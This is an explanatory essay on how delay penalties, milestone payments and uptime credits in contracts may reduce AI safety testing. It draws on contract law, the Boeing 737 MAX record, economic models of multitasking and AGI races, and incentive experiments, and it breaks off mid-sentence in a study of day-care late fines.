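# How performance contracts and penalties affect safety testing in AI deployment

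## Contracts that charge for delay, and the safety work they compete with

A performance contract is an agreement in which payment depends on measured results, such as a delivery date, the punctuality of a train or the uptime of a computer service. Many of these contracts include a delay penalty, which here means any sum a supplier loses by delivering late, whatever the contract calls it. Companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence sign such contracts with customers, investors and data centre owners. They also test their systems for harmful capabilities, behaviour and failures, before release and while the systems are in use. This testing, known as safety evaluation, takes time, so delay penalties make it more expensive.

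There is little direct evidence on whether the extra expense leads anyone to test AI less. Most of what is known comes from older industries, including railways and aviation.

### How contracts put a price on time

The simplest such contract sets a fixed delivery date and liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance that the supplier pays if it delivers late. The US government's standard clause, *52.211-11 Liquidated Damages-Supplies, Services, or Research and Development* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, has a blank for a dollar amount per calendar day. If the purchasing officer writes in $10,000, a delivery 30 days late costs the supplier $300,000. The supplier owes nothing for a delay that is beyond its control and happens without its fault or negligence. This exception would usually cover a storm, but probably not a defect that the supplier's own testers find in its product, which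 is the kind of delay that safety testing can cause.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.501 Policy* calls for a cap on total delay charges where the cap reflects the most the government is likely to lose. A supplier that has reached the cap can test for another week at no further charge under the clause, so the charges add pressure to deliver only before that point.

Cloud computing companies tend to promise uptime and owe service credits, which reduce the customer's future bills, when they miss it. AWS's *Amazon S3 Service Level Agreement*, which covers Amazon's online file storage, gives customers of the standard service a credit worth 10% of the month's charge if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% if it falls below 99.0%, and 100% if it falls below 95.0%. In a 30-day month, those thresholds are about 43 minutes, 7 hours and 36 hours of complete outage. (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service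 Level Agreement* applies the same scale to a service that hosts AI models.) The customer has to claim the credit, cannot demand cash instead, and ordinarily has no other remedy. Because the credit rises in steps, an outage of 8 hours costs AWS the same as one of 30 hours, so engineers who are already past the second threshold can spend most of another day looking for the cause without adding to the credit.

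Britain's railways have no such flat stretches. They use a benchmark regime, in which a party gains if it does better than an agreed level of performance and pays if it does worse. The Office of Rail and Road's *Schedule 8 performance regime* (2024) describes how this works for passenger trains. Network Rail, which runs the track, and each train operator have their own benchmarks for each group of services, in minutes of average lateness over 28 days. A party exactly at its benchmark pays nothing. Otherwise the sum is roughly:

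payment = rate × (actual average lateness − benchmark lateness)

If the result is negative, the payment is reversed and becomes a bonus. With an invented benchmark of 3 minutes and an invented rate of £10,000 a minute, average lateness of 5 minutes costs £20,000 and average lateness of 2 minutes earns £10,000. Every minute of lateness therefore has a price, including minutes spent on an unplanned inspection. Cancelling a train does not avoid the charge, because each cancelled stop counts as a set number of minutes late. The regulator bases Network Rail's rate on the revenue that operators are expected to lose from an extra minute of lateness, so the payments are meant to compensate operators as well as motivate Network Rail.

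A milestone payment is money that a customer or investor releases only when a stated event occurs, such as a commercial launch. In another invented example, an AI developer is to receive $40 million at launch. If a late launch only delays the payment, and the developer borrows at 10% a year, each day of delay costs it about $11,000. If the right to the money lapses on 31 December, launching a day later costs it the full $40 million. The second contract could put far more pressure than the first on a test scheduled for late December, but very little on one scheduled for March.

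Some contracts tie a price rebate to an event other than lateness. The best-known example involves the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing sold as an update of its earlier 737NG. In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would have cut the price of every MAX delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had required simulator training for pilots moving from the older model. The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the aircraft after two fatal crashes, described this term in a finding quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site. Because the trigger was itself a safety requirement, the incentive was more direct than a daily charge for delay.

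In a take-or-pay commitment, a buyer promises to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, told investors that its customers typically reserve capacity for two to five years on these terms. According to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*, such committed contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024. A developer that has reserved $6 million of capacity a month pays $200,000 a day, including the days when a finished model is waiting for its evaluation. The developer owes that money with or without the delay, so the delay itself costs only the revenue the capacity would have earned, less the value of any other use the developer makes of the machines in the meantime, including running the evaluation. This distinction may matter little to a company short of cash.

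### Why courts enforce some of these sums and refuse others

Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, will generally enforce a reasonable sum that the parties agreed in advance, partly because losses from delay are hard to prove afterwards and a figure in the contract saves both sides from arguing over them. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) describes an early example, a shipbuilding contract that charged £500 for each week of late delivery. The House of Lords enforced the sum even though the contract called it a "penalty".

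Courts refuse to enforce punitive sums because contract law exists to give the disappointed party what it bargained for, or money in its place, not to punish the other side. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, a clause fails if the burden it places on the contract-breaker is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who had overstayed a two-hour parking limit by almost an hour, because the landowner had an interest in freeing spaces for other drivers.

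American law ties agreed damages more closely to the harm. The sales statute reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (2014) requires them to be reasonable given the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving loss and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy some other way. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. For federal purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a reasonable forecast of the harm late delivery will cause.

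The English rule against penalties covers only what a party owes for breaking the contract, and the courts do not otherwise review whether a bargain is fair. A supplier that promises to deliver by 1 June can challenge a fixed sum it owes for missing that date, but not a lower price for later delivery if it never promised the date. However, the UK Supreme Court added that judges look at the substance of a term, not its label. In *Cavendish*, the seller of an advertising business lost his right to the last two instalments of the price after he competed with the buyer, and the lead judgment treated this as a price adjustment outside the rule. A careful lawyer could probably draft most milestone payments, rebates, bonuses and take-or-pay commitments to fall outside it as well.

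Even where the rule applies, it gives safety little direct protection. The court compares the sum with the buyer's interest in getting the goods on time. People whom a rushed product might injure are usually not parties to the contract, and the court does not consider their interests in this comparison. A daily charge that matches the buyer's true loss is enforceable, and it can still exceed anything the supplier stands to gain by testing properly.

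Fines set by law differ from contractual penalties. A public authority imposes them on whoever breaks the rule, whether or not that person agreed to pay, and they do not have to correspond to anyone's loss. According to the European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the EU's AI Act requires fines on developers of general-purpose models to be "dissuasive".

### What a safety evaluation takes

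A safety evaluation of an AI system starts from a list of harms to test for. For a general-purpose language model, the list might include helping with cyberattacks and deceiving users. For a system that reads X-rays, it would include missing tumours, and whether the misses cluster in one group of patients. The evaluators find or build tests for each harm and run the system on them. Specialists also try to get round the system's safeguards by hand, which is called red-teaming. Reassuring results need checking too, since a model may fail a test of dangerous ability only because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Finally, someone must compare the results with a standard and decide whether to release the system, add safeguards or hold it back.

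The developer's staff usually do most of the safety work. Some developers also give early access to outside specialists or government institutes, and a hospital or bank that buys a system may test it again in its own setting. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. An outside evaluator who depends on the developer for access may get only the days left in the release schedule, so a deadline in the developer's contract can reduce the testing time of evaluators who are not party to it.

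The length of a safety evaluation depends on what the tests find. A manager can schedule the first round, and if the system passes, the evaluation ends on time. If it fails, engineers have to find and fix the cause, then repeat earlier tests to check that the fix hasn't broken something else (regression testing). Suppose each round takes 21 days and has a one-in-three chance of failure. The average evaluation then lasts 21 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 31.5 days, and one in nine needs three or more rounds, which take at least 63 days. A supplier with a delay penalty pays for these extra rounds only if its testers find a problem, so it has a reason to prefer tests that are unlikely to find one. This danger is subtler than skipping the evaluation and harder for an outsider to notice.

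### An invented example

This example uses invented figures and assumes a single round of evaluation. Delay costs a developer $200,000 a day, so a 21-day evaluation costs $4.2 million. The evaluation would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $5 million. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the evaluation is worth doing, because its benefit exceeds its cost by $0.8 million.

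The developer, though, would bear only 20% of the harm, because most of it would fall on people who could never recover their losses from the company. Its own gain from the evaluation is $1 million, for which it would have to give up $4.2 million. If money is all it considers, it skips the test. In general such a developer tests only if:

share of harm it bears × reduction in risk × size of harm > daily cost of delay × days

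With these numbers, testing would be worth its cost to the developer only if the developer bore more than 84% of the harm. Alternatively, at a 20% share, delay would have to cost less than about $48,000 a day.

The conclusion about society depends on the $200,000 being a real loss to somebody, such as customers waiting for the product. If the buyer loses only $50,000 a day and the rest is a transfer from supplier to buyer, the evaluation costs society about $1 million, and skipping it is a much worse mistake. The developer's own calculation does not change. Courts' dislike of punitive sums may incidentally help safety here, because it limits how far agreed damages can exceed the buyer's interest. But if the real loss from delay exceeded about $238,000 a day, this particular test would not be worth its cost to anyone, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

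### Incentive, decision and harm

The example shows an incentive to test less, but it does not show that the incentive led to an accident. Reading the clause and doing the arithmetic is usually enough to establish whether a contract created such an incentive. Showing that the incentive changed a decision also requires evidence of what the organisation would have done without the clause, either from its internal records or from similar projects on different terms. Showing that the decision then caused harm further requires evidence that the missing work would have found the fault and that somebody would have acted on it.

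The Southwest rebate on the 737 MAX clearly gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid simulator training, but the evidence that it changed Boeing's decisions is only suggestive. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that in 2013 management rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional, computer-based airspeed indicator, partly over cost and partly because it could have jeopardised the programme's aim of avoiding simulator training. But the report also describes tremendous financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and Boeing may well have wanted to spare all its customers the training even without the rebate. Boeing also cut 2,000 work hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics in 2012, and the report gives the motive for that simply as lowering costs. Whether more training or testing would have saved the 346 people who died in the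 two crashes is a separate question.

It is hard to trace harm to a skipped test, even when everyone agrees that the test was skipped. If 100 developers in the hypothetical developer's position all skipped the evaluation, we would expect two disasters on average, and the other 98 developers would have released an inadequately tested system and seen nothing go wrong. We would still expect one disaster if all 100 had run the evaluation.

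## What economic models predict

In economic models of how people divide their effort when they are paid for only part of a job, a stronger reward for speed can reduce safety effort or increase it, depending largely on whether testing slows the developer down or saves time. The hypothetical developer in the previous section could only run its 21-day evaluation or skip it, and every day of testing delayed the launch. Real developers can also adjust how much they test, and some tests save time by catching a fault before engineers build on it.

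### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal hires an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

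A small version of the model, with invented numbers, fits an AI developer (the agent) and its customer (the principal). The developer chooses how much effort to put into speed, s, and into safety, q. The customer pays b for each unit of speed and nothing for safety, which it cannot measure. A daily delay penalty works the same way, since each day saved is worth b to the developer. The developer also has its own stake in safety, worth r per unit, because an accident could cost it customers or bring lawsuits. (In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation r is the agent's aversion to risk, which this version leaves out.) The effort costs the developer

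cost = ½s² + ½q² + γsq

The first two terms mean that each extra unit of a task costs more than the one before. The last term describes how the tasks interact. If γ (gamma) is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and more work on one raises the cost of the other. If γ is negative, they are complements, and more work on one lowers the cost of the other. The model has a sensible solution only if γ is between −1 and 1.

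The developer picks s and q to make bs + rq − cost as large as possible. At the best choice, the last unit of each task costs exactly what it brings in:

b = s + γq

r = q + γs

The first equation gives s = b − γq. Substituting this into the second gives r = q + γb − γ²q, and therefore

q = (r − γb) / (1 − γ²)

This holds as long as both s and q come out positive. With r = 0.6, doubling the reward for speed from 0.5 to 1 has these effects:

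| | Safety effort at b = 0.5 | Safety effort at b = 1 | Speed at b = 0.5 | Speed at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| No interaction (γ = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 1.13 | 1.47 | 1.07 | 1.73 |

With substitutes, safety effort falls by 71%, and it reaches zero at b = 1.2. This is crowding out, a fall in safety effort caused by a stronger reward for something else. With complements, the same change in the contract raises safety effort by 29%. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction and relative size of the changes are meaningful.

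In this model, a bigger stake in safety doesn't prevent crowding out, but it makes the percentage drop in safety effort smaller. If r is 0.9 and the tasks are substitutes, safety effort still falls by 0.33, but from a starting level of 0.87, a drop of 38%.

### Which case fits an AI company

Safety testing and release work are probably substitutes in the last two weeks before a launch. The engineers who could investigate a strange test result are also fixing the bugs that block the release, so time spent on one task leaves less for the other. If the red team finds a way around the safeguards, the launch is delayed.

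Automated tests that run whenever someone changes the code are a better fit for complements. An engineer who breaks something learns about it the same afternoon, while the cause is still easy to find. A company facing a large daily charge for lateness has a good reason to build such a system early in the project. (Nuclear power may be another case of complements, since a plant that neglects safety risks being shut.)

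Most AI companies do both kinds of testing, so the same delay penalty could lead a developer to test more in March and less in December. Counting its total hours of testing might not reveal the change.

A penalty for lateness could also change which harms the developer tests for. Crashes will delay the launch even if the safety team doesn't look for them, so testing for them early saves time. A system that would help someone attack a power station can still launch on schedule, and is likely to be delayed only if a test reveals the problem. The penalty may therefore encourage the same developer to test more for reliability and less for misuse.

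Using more computing power for safety research doesn't always slow AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. These developers can expand safety research without slowing development by taking computing power from customer services. This would cost more for a developer that owes its customers service credits for poor uptime.

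### What a well-informed customer would pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly the principal should reward the task it can measure. In the small version, if the developer does not mind risk, the best reward per unit of speed is

b = value of speed to the customer − γ × value of safety to the customer

Suppose a unit of speed and a unit of safety are each worth 1 to the customer, and γ is 0.5. The customer should then pay 0.5 for speed, because paying more would draw too much effort away from safety. A customer that would lose nothing in an accident should pay 1. These are the two rewards in the table, so a customer that stops caring about safety reduces the developer's safety effort from 0.47 to 0.13, even if it never asks for less testing.

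A harsh delay penalty may suit both parties to a contract when people outside it would suffer most of the harm, so it isn't necessarily a drafting mistake.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the same reasoning to building work. Contracts for remodelling a house seldom reward timely completion, even though delays are common and very disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but homeowners struggle to measure attention to detail. They prove that a homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum in an extreme case, where the contractor can shift attention freely between speed and detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any reward for finishing on time would then draw all the contractor's attention away from quality. They say it is also plausible that homeowners change the design so often that a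 completion clause would lapse anyway.

Like a contractor's attention to detail, AI safety seems harder for customers to check than the specification of an office block. If so, customers who care about safety should be wary of strict deadlines, at least until they can check the testing themselves.

Two other remedies in the 1991 paper don't require anyone to measure safety effort and pay for it. An employer can assign easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. In an AI company, this might mean a separate evaluation team whose pay does not depend on the launch date, although the team would still need enough time in the schedule to run its tests. An employer can also restrict what a worker does, because a constraint can substitute for a reward. One such constraint is a safety gate, a condition that a developer must meet before release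 or payment, whatever the deadline.

### Measures that diverge from the goal

Another fix is to pay for safety as well as speed. In the small model with γ = 0.5, a payment of 0.25 per unit of safety effort would exactly undo the damage from doubling the reward for speed. But the customer needs some measure of safety effort to base the payment on.

Holmstrom and Milgrom credit a related point to the economist George Baker, who published his model in 1992. An accurate measure can still mislead if it tracks the true goal in some circumstances but not others. The agent then works hardest where effort is best rewarded, which may not be where it is most valuable. Baker concluded that employers should use weaker incentives than the standard theory suggested.

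A contract that pays a developer for each completed evaluation encourages it to choose easy tests, which earn as much as hard ones and are less likely to delay the launch. If the contract instead pays for a high score on a benchmark of 1,000 dangerous requests, the developer can train its model to refuse those requests, and the model may still answer them when they are reworded. Paying for an on-time launch has a similar flaw, because the launch date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the product works.

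### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A developer cannot lose more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this limit leads firms to take too little care when they could cause more harm than they can pay for.

The developer in the previous section's example bore 20% of a possible $500 million harm. A company with $100 million in assets would also bear only 20% of that harm, even if the courts held it liable for the full amount. Raising its liability to $1 billion would make no difference, because the company would still have only $100 million to lose.

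A payment deadline can greatly strengthen the incentive to skip safety testing. For example, a start-up may need a $40 million milestone payment by 31 December to avoid bankruptcy, while a proper evaluation would last until mid-January. If it completes the evaluation, it will certainly go bankrupt. If it launches untested, there is a 2% chance of an accident that would also bankrupt it. A larger fine on the company would not change this comparison, because an accident would already bankrupt it. To deter the launch, a penalty would have to fall on someone who would still be solvent after the accident, such as an insurer or the managers personally.

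Large companies can also have little to lose from a harm if nobody can show they caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are difficult to trace to their source.

### Several developers in a race

The models discussed so far have one developer and one customer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

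In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of getting to AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe, called "doom". The first firm to succeed wins a very large prize, but doom hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

In the model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Speed gets any firm the prize sooner, but a firm with rivals can also win a prize that one of them would otherwise have won. It therefore moves money from safety to speed, and its rivals do the same.

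Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, doom is worth −300 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40%. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while its rival builds it gets −120, because it bears the risk of doom with no chance of winning. Joining as an equal competitor is worth −90, so the firm is better off joining. It would join even if its entry raised the chance of doom from 40% to 48%.

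Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can also leave room for more safety work, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has no delay penalty, but the prize for arriving first has much the same effect. A milestone payment that expires, or an investor who will fund only the leader, would make arriving early worth more and should push resources towards speed. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources, which makes them substitutes. The results concern how far competition worsens that conflict, and they are not evidence that the conflict exists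 in any particular company.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause competing firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from what happens to their rivals. A delay penalty would presumably weaken the motive to hold back, because waiting would cost money.

The models also differ on how much one cautious firm can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan adds that the response depends on how the prize works, and rivals may not slow down at all.

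Gan's model estimates how much a month of delay would reduce risk. In its illustrative calibration, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083 (for small risks, cumulative hazard is roughly a probability). The developers' ordinary impatience and the fact that each counts only a third of the danger it creates would justify forgoing a month's delay that lowered the hazard by only 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to competition for the prize.

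A delay penalty would add to the effect of impatience. If it cost a developer 1% of its total stake per month, then by the same logic the developer would need a further 0.03 of hazard reduction to be willing to wait. This is because, with three developers, every private gain from speed counts threefold. The penalty's effect would be four times that of ordinary impatience but less than half that of the contest.

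These figures warrant considerable caution. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, so the contest accounts by construction for whatever impatience does not explain. The calibration also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports a case with a 25% chance, in which the contest matters less. Because Gan holds safety effort fixed, the results concern how fast developers move, not whether they skip tests.

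### When a safety requirement reduces safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a supply chain instead of a race. A generalist builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as health care. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The generalist then decides how much to invest in performance and in safety, and the specialist builds on the result and takes it to market. They split the revenue in fixed proportions, each pays for its own work, and either may decline to take part.

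An invented example, based on the simplest case in the paper, shows how a safety minimum can backfire. It leaves out performance, which doesn't affect the cost of safety in this case. Customers value safety, so each point of it in the finished product brings in $40,000, which the companies share equally. Adding x points costs a company x² thousand dollars, so 10 points cost $100,000.

With no regulation, each company adds 10 points of safety, since an eleventh would cost it $21,000 and earn it only $20,000. The product has 20 points in total, and each company makes $400,000 − $100,000 = $300,000.

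Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 16 points, fewer than the 20 the product already has. The generalist can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 16. The specialist would pay $256,000 for them and receive $320,000, so it would still profit from going ahead. The generalist would also receive $320,000, at no cost, which is more than the $300,000 it made before. The requirement therefore reduces the product's safety from 20 points to 16.

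A minimum of 10 would have changed nothing in this example, because the generalist would make only $200,000 by doing no safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirements backfire in every version of their game with this type of cost, if the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. To backfire, a requirement has to set the minimum at or below the level of safety that the market would have produced without regulation. A requirement can backfire when it applies to the specialist or to both companies, but not when it applies to the generalist alone.

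Stronger requirements on both companies can leave both better off. If the generalist must reach 20 points and the finished product 40, each company spends $400,000 and receives $800,000, so its profit rises from $300,000 to $400,000. Neither would have spent that much on its own, because half the revenue from each point it paid for would have gone to the other company.

A customer could cause the same problem as a regulator. If a hospital's contract requires its software supplier to run a modest safety test, the company that built the underlying model may leave that work to the supplier. If the contract also penalizes late delivery, the supplier has to do the extra work in the weeks before the deadline, when it has the least time. Laufer and colleagues point out that the regulations in their model resemble contracts with minimum terms, so in principle the two companies could agree on the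 better arrangement themselves.

The results cover cases in which performance and safety work make each other cheaper, as well as cases of mild conflict, so they don't depend on speed and safety being substitutes. But the model assumes that a regulator can measure safety as a single number and punish any shortfall, which is much more than anyone can do for AI today. It also assumes that the specialist builds on the safety work it inherits, although adapting an AI model can damage that work, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

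### Where the models are weak

In the small model, the developer's stake in safety, r, is fixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy their work up to a point and will do some of it unpaid, but the contract does not change what they enjoy. Once a contract attaches money to the launch date, real engineers might start to see a late launch as a cost to avoid and stop seeing careful testing as part of their job. If doubling the reward for speed also lowered r from 0.6 to 0.4, safety effort would fall by a third even if the tasks did not interact. Whether payment changes motives in this way has to be tested in experiments.

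These models also assume that firms know the risks they face, so they leave out the main reason to run an evaluation, which is to discover those risks. A developer estimates its potential losses from what it believes could go wrong, and one that tests very little may never find out that it was too optimistic. It can even benefit from not knowing, since an undiscovered fault doesn't delay the release. But a developer that is unsure of the risks may value testing more than the models imply, because a clean result lets it sell the product with confidence.

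The reward for speed is constant in the small model, but in real contracts it varies because of caps and expiry dates. The pressure could therefore be mild on average over a project but overwhelming on the day of the release decision.

Finally, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is static, so firms choose once and cannot observe and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out this limitation in the kind of model their model extends, and study two firms that can each stop development at any time. Each firm weighs the profit gain from further development against the risk of disaster. If another month would add 3% to profits, a firm continues when the risk is 2% but prefers to stop when it is 4%, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk exceeds the gain. But if they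 find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes, and they always do if they have little trust in each other's good sense.

In this setting, a contract could do damage by changing what rivals expect. If missing a milestone would bankrupt a developer, it looks to competitors as if that developer will never stop, which gives them a reason not to stop either. Liability may have the opposite effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a related model by the same two economists, firms find it easier to sustain a slower pace if they bear some of society's losses.

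### When to expect crowding out

Together, the models suggest that a performance contract is most likely to reduce safety effort under five conditions. An outsider could at least partly check each of them.

- Safety is hard to measure. If the customer can't tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, it can neither pay for the first nor reject the second.
- Speed and safety are substitutes. The signs are tests that come late in the schedule, and testers who share staff or machines with the people preparing the launch. It would count against this condition if the teams that test most also tend to deliver on time.
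- The reward for speed is strong on the day someone decides whether to test. An investigator would need the whole payment schedule, including caps and expiry dates, and not just the headline penalty.
- The firm's own stake in safety is small, because it has few assets, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm, or because nobody could trace the harm back to it.
- No safety gate binds. A gate binds when it forces the firm to do more than it would have done anyway.

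In the small model, safety effort falls whenever the tasks are substitutes and nobody pays for safety or requires it. The strength of the reward and the size of the firm's stake determine how far it falls and whether it reaches zero. A study that finds no loss of testing despite strong penalties, late testing and no safety gate would therefore be real evidence against the theory, but finding no visible loss under a modest delay penalty would not refute it.

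Suppose the contract in the earlier example includes a gate that requires safety effort of at least 0.4. At a reward of 0.5, the developer already puts in 0.47, so the gate makes no difference. At a reward of 1, the developer would put in only 0.13 without the gate. The gate raises this to 0.4 and reduces speed from 0.93 to 0.8. This works only if someone can verify the level of effort. If the customer checks only that a test took place, the developer can satisfy the gate with the easiest test available.

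## Experiments on targets, penalties and paid inspectors

Experiments can show whether people cut unrewarded work as the models predict. Random assignment creates a comparison group under different terms, which the Boeing record lacked. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned delay penalties to AI developers, so the closest evidence comes from experiments with factory workers, parents, car dealers and pollution auditors. None of these experiments measured how deadlines affect safety testing.

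### Paying for quantity when nobody checks quality

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction at five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers counted what each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of it and didn't record who had made the faulty items. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked everything and traced each mistake to the worker who made it.

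After a baseline round, each worker spent one round (usually a day) on a bonus scheme and another without it, in random order. The scheme paid a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which the researchers set about 24% above average output. The bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Workers produced 16.2% more with the bonus than with the letter alone, but they also made more mistakes. The defect rate, meaning mistakes as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, averaged 1.2% in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Hong and colleagues found a clearer increase, of 72.4%, when they compared each worker with herself. The direction of this estimate is probably more reliable than its size,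 because a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects and the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the choice of number made no difference.

In the within-worker comparison, the letter alone raised output by 9.4% over the baseline without raising the defect rate. Working faster did not itself cause mistakes, at least up to that speed.

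In the factories, the bonus still added more correct work than mistakes. On the average rates, workers without the bonus made about 12 mistakes in every 1,000 steps where a mistake was possible. With the bonus, they completed about 1,162 steps in the same time and made about 19 mistakes. A clock factory can tolerate seven more mistakes, but a safety team might not be able to if one of them was a missed fault in a system about to launch.

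The effect depended heavily on how the factory already paid its workers. The bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0% among workers on a flat hourly wage. Output rose by only 3.7% among those already on piece rates, and their defect rate did not change significantly. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), reports the same split. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. The small model in the previous section can't produce this result, because in it an extra reward for speed reduces safety effort by the same amount whatever the existing reward. Hong and colleagues produce it by assuming that effort becomes disproportionately harder as people approach their limit.

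If AI developers resemble the piece-rate workers, a delay penalty may add little to the pressure they already feel from competitors. Testing could then be just as thin at a developer with no delay penalty, and a comparison of the two contracts would show no difference even though time pressure was harming testing at both companies. But this part of the factory evidence is weaker than the rest. The factories chose their own pay systems, so workers were not randomly assigned to piece rates, and those on piece rates sped up so little that their results provide little evidence about the trade-off.

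### When someone can see the quality

Other experiments have found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues describe one by Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which paid referees to submit their reports before a deadline. Refereeing is closer to safety evaluation than packing clocks is, since a referee's job is to find faults in somebody else's work. The referees became significantly faster and their recommendations to the editor were no worse, but their reports to the papers' authors got slightly shorter. The editor knew who the referees were, but the papers' authors didn't.

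Hossain and List (2012) tested a quantity bonus in one of the five Fujian factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality, and found no sign that workers sacrificed it. Hong and colleagues think that whether employers can see quality explains much of the difference between their result and the weaker effects in earlier studies, where employers usually watched quality and expected to keep the same workers. They advise employers who cannot pay for every part of a job to observe the unpaid parts and perhaps publish the results.

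This fits the condition in the previous section that crowding out occurs only when safety is hard to measure. It also suggests a cheaper remedy than paying for safety. A customer could require the developer to name the people who ran each evaluation and hand over their full results. That would help only if the customer had someone who could judge the results, as a journal editor can generally judge a referee's report.

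### How a fine becomes a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied a charge for lateness, which resembles a delay penalty more closely than the factory's bonus for speed does. The subjects were parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children when parents were late, but the contract did not mention any consequence for lateness.

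The researchers recorded late collections for four weeks. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. A parent who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. (A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.) After twelve weeks they withdrew the fine without explanation and kept counting for another four. Averaging their figures for each centre gives the following number of late collections a week:

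| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled over three or four weeks, as if parents were testing how far they could go, and it stayed high after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first assumes only self-interest. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict owner might have expelled the child. Suppose being late one more time is worth 15 shekels to a parent, expulsion would cost him 5,000, and he thinks there is a 1% chance of it. The expected cost is 50 shekels, so he comes on time. When the owner introduces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent infers that the owner is lenient and will do nothing worse. Being late is worth more to him than the fine, so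 he comes late. After the fine is withdrawn, he still believes the owner is lenient, so he keeps coming late.

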